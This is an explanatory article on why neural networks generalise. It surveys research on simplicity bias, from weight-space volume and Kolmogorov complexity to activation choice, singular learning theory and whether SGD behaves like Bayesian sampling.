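# The simplicity bias of neural networks: how weight size and sparsity shape the functions they learn

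## Why a network that fits its data still has to choose between functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input might be the pixel values of a photograph and its output a label such as "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce functions that are simple in some sense, even though countless more complicated functions would match the examples equally well. Many researchers regard this bias as the best available explanation of why networks work on data they were not trained on.

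The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes how the loss changes with every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Usually each step uses only a small batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. A network interpolates the data if it gets every training example exactly right, and generalises if it also does well on new examples. The training loss doesn't include new examples, so a low loss alone is no reason to expect the network to generalise.

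### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by assuming that a model's family of functions is too small to fit arbitrary labels, so a function in it that fits the training labels has probably captured a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this explanation applies to neural networks. They took CIFAR10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained standard networks on it without retuning anything.

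One of these, a small version of the Inception image network with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set but only 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance for ten classes. When trained on the true labels, with no weight penalty or data augmentation, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

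Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n distinct training inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. It then gives each point a neuron that outputs zero up to a threshold just below that point and rises in a straight line after it, which takes n weights for the thresholds. The first point activates one neuron, the next point two, and so on. The n output weights can therefore be set in order, each correcting the output at its own point without changing it at earlier points. For CIFAR10, whose images enter the network as 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, the total is 102,352 weights. Another 20,000 would cover the 10,000 test images. So, as long as no image occurs twice, a network of this form with 122,352 weights can fit every training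 label and get every test image wrong, yet training on real labels somehow avoids such functions.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this called for a new theory. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 under a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It passes smoothly through structured data and can still fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR10 results with partly random labels. Wilson therefore seems right that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. But his polynomial's preference for low powers comes from the penalty he added to the objective. Zhang and colleagues trained their Inception network without penalties, so the source of its preference remains to be found.

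### Counting the functions that fit

Counting alone shows that there must be some preference among functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Three of its values are known, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0).

There are 19^19 such functions. The observations fix three outputs and leave 16 open, so 19^16 functions still fit, about 288 quintillion. Of these, exactly 19^15 give 0 at input 0, 19^15 give 1, and so on up to 18. The same holds at every other unseen input. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular output at a given unseen input.

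Most people would still answer 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits too, since the product is zero at the three observed inputs, and it gives f(0) = 9. The size of the family each function belongs to doesn't settle the choice. Cubics form a family of 130,321, against 361 straight lines, and a larger family is more likely to fit three points by luck. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the second function also belongs to a family of just 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family looks contrived, but this impression is itself a preference among functions that doesn't come from the three observations.

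A learner cannot get this preference from past experience alone. Every problem already solved is one data point in a larger learning problem, that of guessing which function comes next, and there too many answers fit the data. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. In the best-known version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses this version at length and points out that nearly all possible problems have no pattern, so a uniform average over them is mostly an average over noise. Networks can beat chance without contradicting the theorem because the problems people pose are far from a uniform sample, and the networks' preferences happen to suit them.

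### From weights to functions

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well. This preference is hard to describe in a network because training changes the weights, while generalisation depends on the function. The parameter-function map links the two by taking each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The map sends many settings to the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one positive weight, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by a second weight. Only the product of the two weights matters, so weights of 1 and 6 compute the same function as weights of 2 and 3.

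If we draw a network's weights at random, some functions turn up more often than others. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute f. Discarding every draw that fails to fit the training data gives the posterior, in which functions that don't fit have probability zero and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up by the same factor. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is uniform over the functions that fit, and each possible value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. If the straight line is a million times more likely than the cubic under the prior, it is still a million times more likely after three observations that both functions fit.

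Gradient descent follows a path from a starting point rather than drawing weights at random until some setting fits, so it may reach certain functions more or less often than their share of the prior would suggest. The part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm, without an explicit penalty in the objective, is called the implicit bias.

### Three ways to measure the weights

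Several accounts of simplicity refer to the size of the weights, which can be measured in more than one way. The L0 count is the number of nonzero weights. The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and it ranks weight vectors in the same order as the sum of squares itself.

A small model takes three numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results. It has two training examples, (1, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 4), which should both give 36. Infinitely many weight vectors fit both examples exactly. The table lists the best of them by each measure.

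| Weights | Non-zero weights (L0) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) | Output for the new input (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (36, 0, 0) | 1 | 36 | 1,296 | 36 |
| (0, 9, 9) | 2 | 18 | 162 | 0 |
| (4, 8, 8) | 3 | 20 | 144 | 4 |

L0 favours one large weight. L2 penalises large weights so heavily that it spreads the weight across all three inputs. L1 falls in between, and here it drops the first input because the other two produce more output per unit of weight. All three solutions have zero training loss, but their predictions for the new input differ widely.

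Weight decay is the usual way of acting on the L2 norm. At every step it shrinks each weight by a small fraction and then makes the ordinary gradient step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the decay and ∇L the gradient of the loss. Plain gradient descent on the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squares produces exactly the same step. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, weight decay moved the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03% (without other aids), and with decay switched on the network could still fit random labels perfectly. At the strength they used, decay was clearly not the main reason that it generalised.

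### Short programs

A measure from computer science ignores weights altogether. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Compare two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101110010110001010001111010010

A program for the first string can amount to "print 01 sixteen times". If the pattern continued to a million digits, the program would need only a few more characters. The second string looks like a run of coin flips, and if a million real coin flips followed, the program would almost certainly have to contain them all. Most strings can't be compressed much. By a bound that Goldblum and colleagues quote, at most one string in 1,024 has a program 11 or more bits shorter than itself. Similarly, for a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program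 that computes f.

No program can compute K in general. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would then be a description of the string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds are easy to get, though, because a string's complexity is at most the combined length of its compressed file and the decompressor.

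K also depends on the computer. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and this constant is the same for every string. It makes little difference for million-digit strings, but it can change which of two small objects has the lower K. In the 19-value example, about 81 bits are enough to write out any function, and one can build a universal machine on which the cubic has a shorter program than the straight line.

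The universal prior of Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s, turns program length into a probability:

P(f) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that compute f,

where |p| is the length of p in bits, and no valid program is the beginning of another. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Prediction with this prior comes with strong guarantees against every computable rival, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

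Does a preference for short descriptions earn good generalisation, or merely assume it? Wilson points to a theorem. Fix any prior before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's error rate on new examples then exceeds its training error by at most

√((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for n training examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with prior probability 2^(−1,000) has a gap of at most 8.3 percentage points, and one with 2^(−10,000) at most 26. The number of weights does not appear. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that such bounds are tight only where the functions that fit the data also score well under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The objection holds. The theorem is true for any prior, including one that puts most of its weight on the contrived cubic. It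 does explain why a network generalises once its preferences match the data; that they match is a separate fact, which needs evidence of its own.

### Four possible sources

Researchers have looked for the networks' preference in four places, and "simple" means something different in each.

The first explanation is volume in weight space. If some functions occupy a far larger share of the possible weight settings than others, even a random search will mostly find those functions. On this account, a simple function is one that very many weight settings produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that such functions also tend to compress well.

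Another candidate is the path of training, which counts a function as simple if gradient descent reaches it from its starting point. In the three-weight model above, gradient descent from zero ends at (4, 8, 8), the solution with the smallest L2 norm, even though the loss has no L2 penalty.

A third meaning of simplicity comes from explicit weight penalties. In this sense, a function is simple if it has a low representation cost, meaning that the given architecture can compute it with a small weight norm. The fourth meaning is sparsity, or having few non-zero elements. It matters whether one counts weights, neurons, activations (the neurons' outputs on a given input) or relevant inputs.

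A smaller norm also does not guarantee better generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark exactly with a kernel method, a linear model over a fixed set of features, using the solution with the smallest L2 norm. On raw pixels, its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms are not directly comparable because they refer to different features, just as program lengths on two different machines are not directly comparable.

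## How much of weight space each function occupies

A network can leave many of its weights unused. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the weight leading out of a neuron is zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the function. A function that needs only a few neurons therefore leaves most of the weights free. Random weights compute such a function far more often than one that needs every neuron to be finely adjusted, which leaves almost no weights free. On the volume account, these differences in P(f), the probability that random weights compute f, are the main reason trained networks generalise.

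### Likely functions have short descriptions

A coding argument links P(f) to program length. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can, in principle, compute P(f) for every function and give each function a binary codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function with probability 1/1,024 gets a codeword of about 10 bits. The codeword and a program for the parameter-function map together identify f, so

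K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + a constant.

Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + constant). So if the architecture has a short description, any function that occupies a large share of weight space must have one too.

Since no program computes K in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a practical version that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for input-output maps of many kinds:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

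Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, such as a compressed size, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The parameter-function map has to meet several conditions. It must be simple compared with its typical output. A fully connected network easily meets this condition, because the length of the program that describes it grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs n, whereas a typical Boolean function of n inputs requires 2^n bits. There must be many possible functions, and many more weight settings than functions. The map must also be non-linear. Under a linear map, the settings that give one output are a shifted copy of those that give any other, so all outputs occupy equal shares of weight space. Finally, the map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which have short programs but large compressed sizes.

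The bound only sets an upper limit on a function's share of weight space, so a function with a short program may still have a very small share. A map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy the bound. Determining whether networks are biased at all therefore requires experiments or proofs about particular architectures.

### Counting functions in a small network

A Boolean function takes a row of zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. Seven inputs have 128 possible rows, so a string of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and one output, which is large enough to compute almost all of these functions. They drew between 10^7 and 10^10 random settings of the weights, recorded the string that each setting produced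 and counted how often each string appeared.

Some functions came up again and again, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r), a formula with no adjustable constants. Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolate this curve to functions too rare to ever appear in a sample, and estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. The draws themselves can cover at most ten of those orders. The curve hardly changed when the weights were drawn from Gaussian or uniform distributions with several different variances.

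Their stand-in for K comes from the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, where each word is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The string 01010101 splits into 0, 1 and 010101, since everything after the second digit repeats earlier digits. The string 01101001 splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and a leftover 1. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. This gives 9 for 01010101 and 15 for 01101001. For a constant string, the complexity is just the logarithm, which is 3 for eight digits and 7 for 128.

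In a sample of 10^8 draws, every function with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially with complexity, as in the bound. Measuring complexity by the size of a function's smallest logical formula, or by two measures of how often its output changes when inputs flip, gave similar results. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on targets of varying complexity. Its error on unseen inputs rose with the target's complexity, and on truly random targets it did no better than guessing.

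Direct counting is impossible for larger networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead estimated the probability of each labelling that a four-layer convolutional network gave to 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They used a Gaussian process, which matches a network of infinite width. Labellings were far more probable when few images lay close to an input with a different label. This evidence is less direct than a count because it relies on the approximation, and it covers only 250 random networks.

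### A proof for the simplest network

The perceptron is a network with a single neuron. It multiplies each of its n binary inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove that this model has an inductive bias. They assume that the neuron has no bias term (a constant added to the sum) and that each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size and whatever the other weights. If t is the number of the 2^n possible inputs that the perceptron labels 1, then every t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability exactly 2^(−n).

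The proof holds the sizes of the weights fixed and varies only their signs. The lowest possible sum, −N, comes from the input that switches on exactly the negative weights. Every other input differs from this one by switching off some set of negative weights, switching on some set of positive ones, or both, and each change raises the sum by the size of that weight. An input therefore gets the label 1 exactly when the sizes of the weights in its set add up to more than N, and t is the number of such sets. N is itself the total for the set of negative weights, so as the signs run through all 2^n combinations, N runs through the totals of all 2^n sets. For continuous weights, ties between these totals have probability zero. No set exceeds the largest total, one set exceeds the next largest, and so on down to zero, which every set except the empty one exceeds, so each t occurs exactly once.

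For n = 3 and weights of sizes 1, 2 and 4, the eight combinations are:

| Weights | N | Inputs labelled 1 (t) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2, −4) | 7 | 0 |
| (1, −2, −4) | 6 | 1 |
| (−1, 2, −4) | 5 | 2 |
| (1, 2, −4) | 4 | 3 |
| (−1, −2, 4) | 3 | 4 |
| (1, −2, 4) | 2 | 5 |
| (−1, 2, 4) | 1 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 4) | 0 | 7 |

The function that outputs 0 for every input is the only one with t = 0, so it gets the whole 1/8. It would get 1/256 if all 256 Boolean functions of three inputs were equally likely. Three functions share the 1/8 for t = 1, an average of 1/24 each. With seven inputs, the all-zero function gets 1/128, compared with 2^(−128) if all functions were equally likely.

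The theorem establishes a preference for lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same label, but this is a rather limited kind of simplicity. The function "output 1 if the first input is 1" is very simple but balanced, so the theorem does not predict a preference for it. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found by sampling that, among functions with the same t, simpler ones tend to be more likely, though this bias depends on the distribution of the weights and is weaker for uniform than for Gaussian weights. They also prove that, for networks of infinite width, each added ReLU layer strengthens the preference for lopsided functions.

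Lopsidedness alone cannot account for the earlier results on generalisation. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a similar network only on targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the test error still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

All of these networks had a strong simplicity bias, but some other property they shared might explain why they generalised well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of the bias. They used tanh neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1. Deep tanh networks with small random weights are in an ordered regime, where similar inputs give similar outputs. With large weights they become chaotic, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Increasing the standard deviation σ of the weights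 weakens the simplicity bias in P(f).

The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and again computed Boolean functions of seven inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained them on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. On simple targets, test error was much lower at σ = 1 than at σ = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones. The σ = 1 network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network most often learned a more complex one. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

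Yet Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimated that the σ = 8 prior still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, which is nearly what they measured at σ = 1. If P(f) instead falls as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 together are 2^16 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A random draw is then almost certain to be complex, even though any single function of complexity 20 is 2^64 times as likely as any single one of complexity 100.

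One possible confound is that σ also sets the starting weights for gradient descent, which may make training easier or harder. However, Mingard, Rees and colleagues predicted the results without modelling the training process. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 1 in 850 for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. They multiplied this probability by the measured prior over complexity, and the product matched the main features of the functions the trained networks learned, for both values of σ and for several targets and training set sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR10, test error also rose with σ and with the depth of the tanh network. Those networks are too large for the same calculation, so the evidence for them is only a matching trend.

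### Other activations and architectures

The choice of tanh mattered in these experiments, because with ReLU neurons the bias barely changes with σ. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many architectures with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of points and measured the complexity of its outputs in three ways: average frequency as a sum of waves, average order as a sum of polynomials, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

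Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations computed much more complex functions as either increased. Part of the reason is that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten also multiplies its output by ten but keeps its shape, whereas the same change turns a gentle tanh curve into something close to a step. The number of neurons per layer made no difference to complexity.

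Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, pushed networks towards low complexity whatever the activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity even with ReLU. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, which gradient descent can train but which is useless in practice. So the simplicity bias depends on the designs researchers have settled on, and other neural networks can lack it.

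Teney and colleagues tested whether the bias of random networks carries over to trained ones, using a task with an adjustable frequency. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M, for M = 10, 7 or 4. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the version with M = 10. On the others, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once a constant factor in front of the activation had shifted their bias towards more complex functions. The harder versions needed a larger factor. Some activations failed at every setting, so matching the bias to the complexity of the task is not enough for a network to learn it.

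A simplicity bias can also lead a network to learn the wrong pattern. In another experiment by Teney and colleagues, both a handwritten digit and a coloured band next to it predicted the training label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, while those biased towards intermediate complexity recognised the digit best.

Most of these networks were small, and many had only two inputs. The same team also tested an untrained language model, GPT-2, by generating 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (pieces of text), each with fresh random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible, and the choice of activation function affected their complexity much as it had in the small networks. A later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification,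 the search found a function nearly identical to ReLU or its smooth variant GELU. For several other tasks, it found activation functions that favour more complex functions and outperform ReLU.

### What Lempel-Ziv complexity misses

The remainder task also shows that the networks' kind of simplicity differs from program length. "Add the numbers, divide by 4 and check the remainder" is a very short program, but a ReLU network does not generalise to it. The classic example of such a function is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. With three inputs, parity's outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs, form the string 01101001 from above. Its complexity of 15 is the highest possible for a string of eight digits. The measure is crude on such short strings, but it can overrate the complexity of longer ones too, because Lempel-Ziv compression relies on repeated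 stretches, and a short program can generate a lot of structure that contains few of them.

Valle Pérez and colleagues note that Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, although the effect is small for simple orderings. They also drew target functions at random from the network's own prior, and some of these reached the maximum complexity. The network still generalised better than chance on those functions, which it could not do on truly random ones, so it must have used some regularity that the Lempel-Ziv measure did not detect.

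Two papers differ on how much the link to Kolmogorov complexity matters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) defends such measures as a practical, concrete way to compare functions, not the only possible definition of simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every predictor amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, so finding one such code inside neural networks is no surprise. It adds that treating this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". This seems too dismissive of the sampling results, because a code chosen before the experiment, without reference to neural networks, ranked the common functions well, though nothing guaranteed that it would. But the results support a claim about compressible tables of outputs, and inferring short programs from compressible tables fails for functions as ordinary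 as parity.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

For some functions, we can calculate a lower bound on the share of weight space they occupy. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) consider a narrow teacher network that produces the correct labels and a much wider student network that has to learn them. Each weight of the student takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

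A student with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 101,000 weights, leaving out bias terms. It computes the same function as a teacher with one hidden layer of 5 neurons if 5 of its neurons copy the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights, while the other 99,500 weights can take any value. With Q = 16, the teacher's function therefore has a probability of at least 16^(−1,500). This is tiny, but far larger than 16^(−101,000), the probability of a function that only one setting of the student's weights computes.

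The link to generalisation comes from a procedure that draws random weights until some setting fits all the training data. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the teacher's function. Since the teacher fits the data, the search ends after about 1/p draws at most, so it amounts to choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that was fixed before anyone saw the data. A short list is unlikely to contain a bad function that fits by luck. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

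(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

training examples are enough for a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 41,700 examples. A bound that counted all settings of the student's weights would require about 2.8 million.

In deeper networks, the student's width has a larger effect on the number of examples needed, because each neuron that copies a teacher neuron must have zero weights on its connections from all the surplus neurons in the layer before it. If each neuron also has a single scaling factor, as in some common architectures, setting that factor to zero turns off the whole neuron. The number of examples needed then depends mostly on the size of the teacher and only linearly on the width of the student.

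The result requires a narrow teacher to exist, and for real data nobody knows whether one does. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would account for a test error of 25% for ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet if a teacher with a twentieth of its channels, about 159,000 weights, could label the images correctly. They could not check whether such a teacher exists. Their main theorem also requires that each weight take only a limited number of values. The version for continuous weights covers only networks with one hidden layer and requires the data to lie a certain distance from the teacher's boundaries.

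Drawing random weights until they fit the training data is rarely practical. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a simple target needs comparatively few draws because its prior share is large. Even so, Chiang and colleagues could not use the procedure with more than a few dozen training examples. The networks they obtained this way generalised about as well as trained ones.

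### The learning coefficient

P(f) measures the weights that compute f exactly. The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how much volume lies close to the best weights. A simple example has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and two possible losses.

The loss w₁² + w₂² arises when each weight multiplies its own input and the right output is always zero. It is below 0.0001 only inside a circle of radius 0.01, which covers about 0.008% of the square. The loss w₁²·w₂² arises when both weights multiply the same input, one after the other. This loss is small when either weight is close enough to zero, so the region below 0.0001 is a cross along the two axes that covers about 5.6% of the square. Tightening the limit to 0.000001 shrinks the circle's area by 99%, while the cross still covers about 0.8% of the square.

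The learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. As the allowed error ε goes to zero, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The circle has λ = 1 and the cross has λ = 1/2. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2. Redundant weights make λ smaller.

Its importance comes from Bayesian learning, which multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting w by e^(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n training examples. The free energy Fₙ of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the total over that region, so a region with low free energy has a high posterior probability. Watanabe's formula is

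Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n,

where w* is the best setting in the region. With 50,000 examples, a region with λ = 10 beats one with λ = 100 unless the latter's loss is lower by about 0.019 per example. With a million examples, an advantage of 0.0012 is enough. More data therefore shifts the balance towards accurate solutions that take up less volume.

The formula holds for large n and leaves out smaller terms. It assumes that the examples are independent and that the prior is positive near w*. It also assumes that the loss equals minus the log-probability of the data and is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. ReLU networks don't satisfy the last assumption at their kinks. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, not gradient descent.

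λ partly reflects description length, since weights that need less precision take fewer bits to write down, but it also depends on how well a computation corrects errors. Suppose a computation uses three instructions, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, each between 0 and 1, are the probabilities of misreading them. If any single mistake spoils the output, the chance of an error is about w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is below 0.0001 on roughly 2 parts in 10 trillion of the weight space. If the three instructions are copies of one another and a majority vote decides, an error takes two mistakes. The chance is then about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃, which is below 0.0001 on about 2 parts in a million. Both designs have three instructions, but the one that corrects errors fills about ten million times the volume. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) develops this idea for Turing machines, the standard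 mathematical model of a computer. It shows that two machines with the same outputs can have different geometry around them, so that Bayesian learning can distinguish between them.

### What the geometry leaves open

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the perceptron theorem, argues in the LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Its main results concern very large amounts of data, whereas the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. His more fundamental objection is that the theory does not explain why the functions with low learning coefficients should be the ones that suit real problems.

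Suppose the seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled had a final step that flipped the output on a fixed, randomly chosen half of the 128 inputs. Each function would then have the volume and learning coefficient that its flipped counterpart had before, so the constant function's large share of weight space would go to a random-looking function. The free-energy formula would apply just as well, but the network would generalise terribly on ordinary tasks. It would, however, violate one of the conditions of the simplicity-bias bound, because its description would have to specify which inputs are flipped. The simplicity of the architecture, rather than the geometry of the loss, rules out such cases.

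Defenders of the theory can reply that λ governs generalisation once the architecture and the target are fixed. For a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior, and whose network can represent the truth, the expected excess loss on new data is approximately λ/n. After 50,000 examples, a target with λ = 10 has an expected excess loss of about 0.0002 per example, however complicated it may look by some other standard. Defenders can also point to the work on Turing machines, where λ reflects the internal structure of a program. Both replies are correct, but they take the architecture as given, which is what Skalse's objection is about. Answering it requires showing which functions have low λ in actual networks. The narrow-teacher theorem does something similar for P(f). Assuming that weights can take only a limited number of values, it shows that functions a few neurons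 can compute get a large share of weight space.

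## What gradient descent prefers without any penalty

The narrow-teacher theorem and the free-energy formula both describe learners that sample their weights, but real networks are trained by gradient descent. One view is that this matters little, because gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling from P(f) would after discarding the draws that don't fit the training data. A rival view is that gradient descent adds its own bias, so training can be much more likely to produce one function than another with an equal share of weight space.

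### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the first claim by counting how often training found each function. They trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times from fresh random weights. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 test images and treated two runs as finding the same function if all 100 labels agreed, which allows 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. Randomly drawn weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so for comparison they took a million samples from a Gaussian process conditioned on those images.

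The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and a function's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The frequencies also correlated well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and four other optimisers. The proposed explanation is that gradient descent will usually reach a function from more starting points if the function occupies a vastly larger region of weight space.

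The agreement is impressive, but less had to match than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that have trouble with the same few digits will therefore rank the functions in much the same order. Training also stopped at the first pass without errors, which leaves out anything gradient descent does afterwards, although a check with 64 further passes, using the optimiser Adagrad, gave a similar match.

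The match was much worse when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The shared functions still covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks', and the test errors were 5.80% and 13.4% respectively. Noisy labels rule out the simplest functions, and P(f) varies less among those that remain, so other influences can matter more. Even with clean labels, the test error with the optimiser Adam rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues regard such differences as a separate question from why networks generalise at all. That seems reasonable, because the differences are small compared with the 50% error rate of guessing.

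### Drawing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks generalize when trained without gradients. They first showed that small networks can fit the training data and still fail the test, by training them on 11 points with a "poisoned" loss that also rewarded mistakes on five test points. Ordinary training on the same 11 points does not reveal such networks. They then tried several gradient-free methods, including guess-and-check, the random search described earlier. They found that, with few training examples, the other methods also matched SGD's test accuracy.

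Teney and colleagues object to the title. They got the same result after replacing the loss function, but not after replacing the architecture with their network that isn't biased toward any frequency. They take this to mean that random sampling works because nearly all random ReLU networks compute simple functions, whatever the loss.

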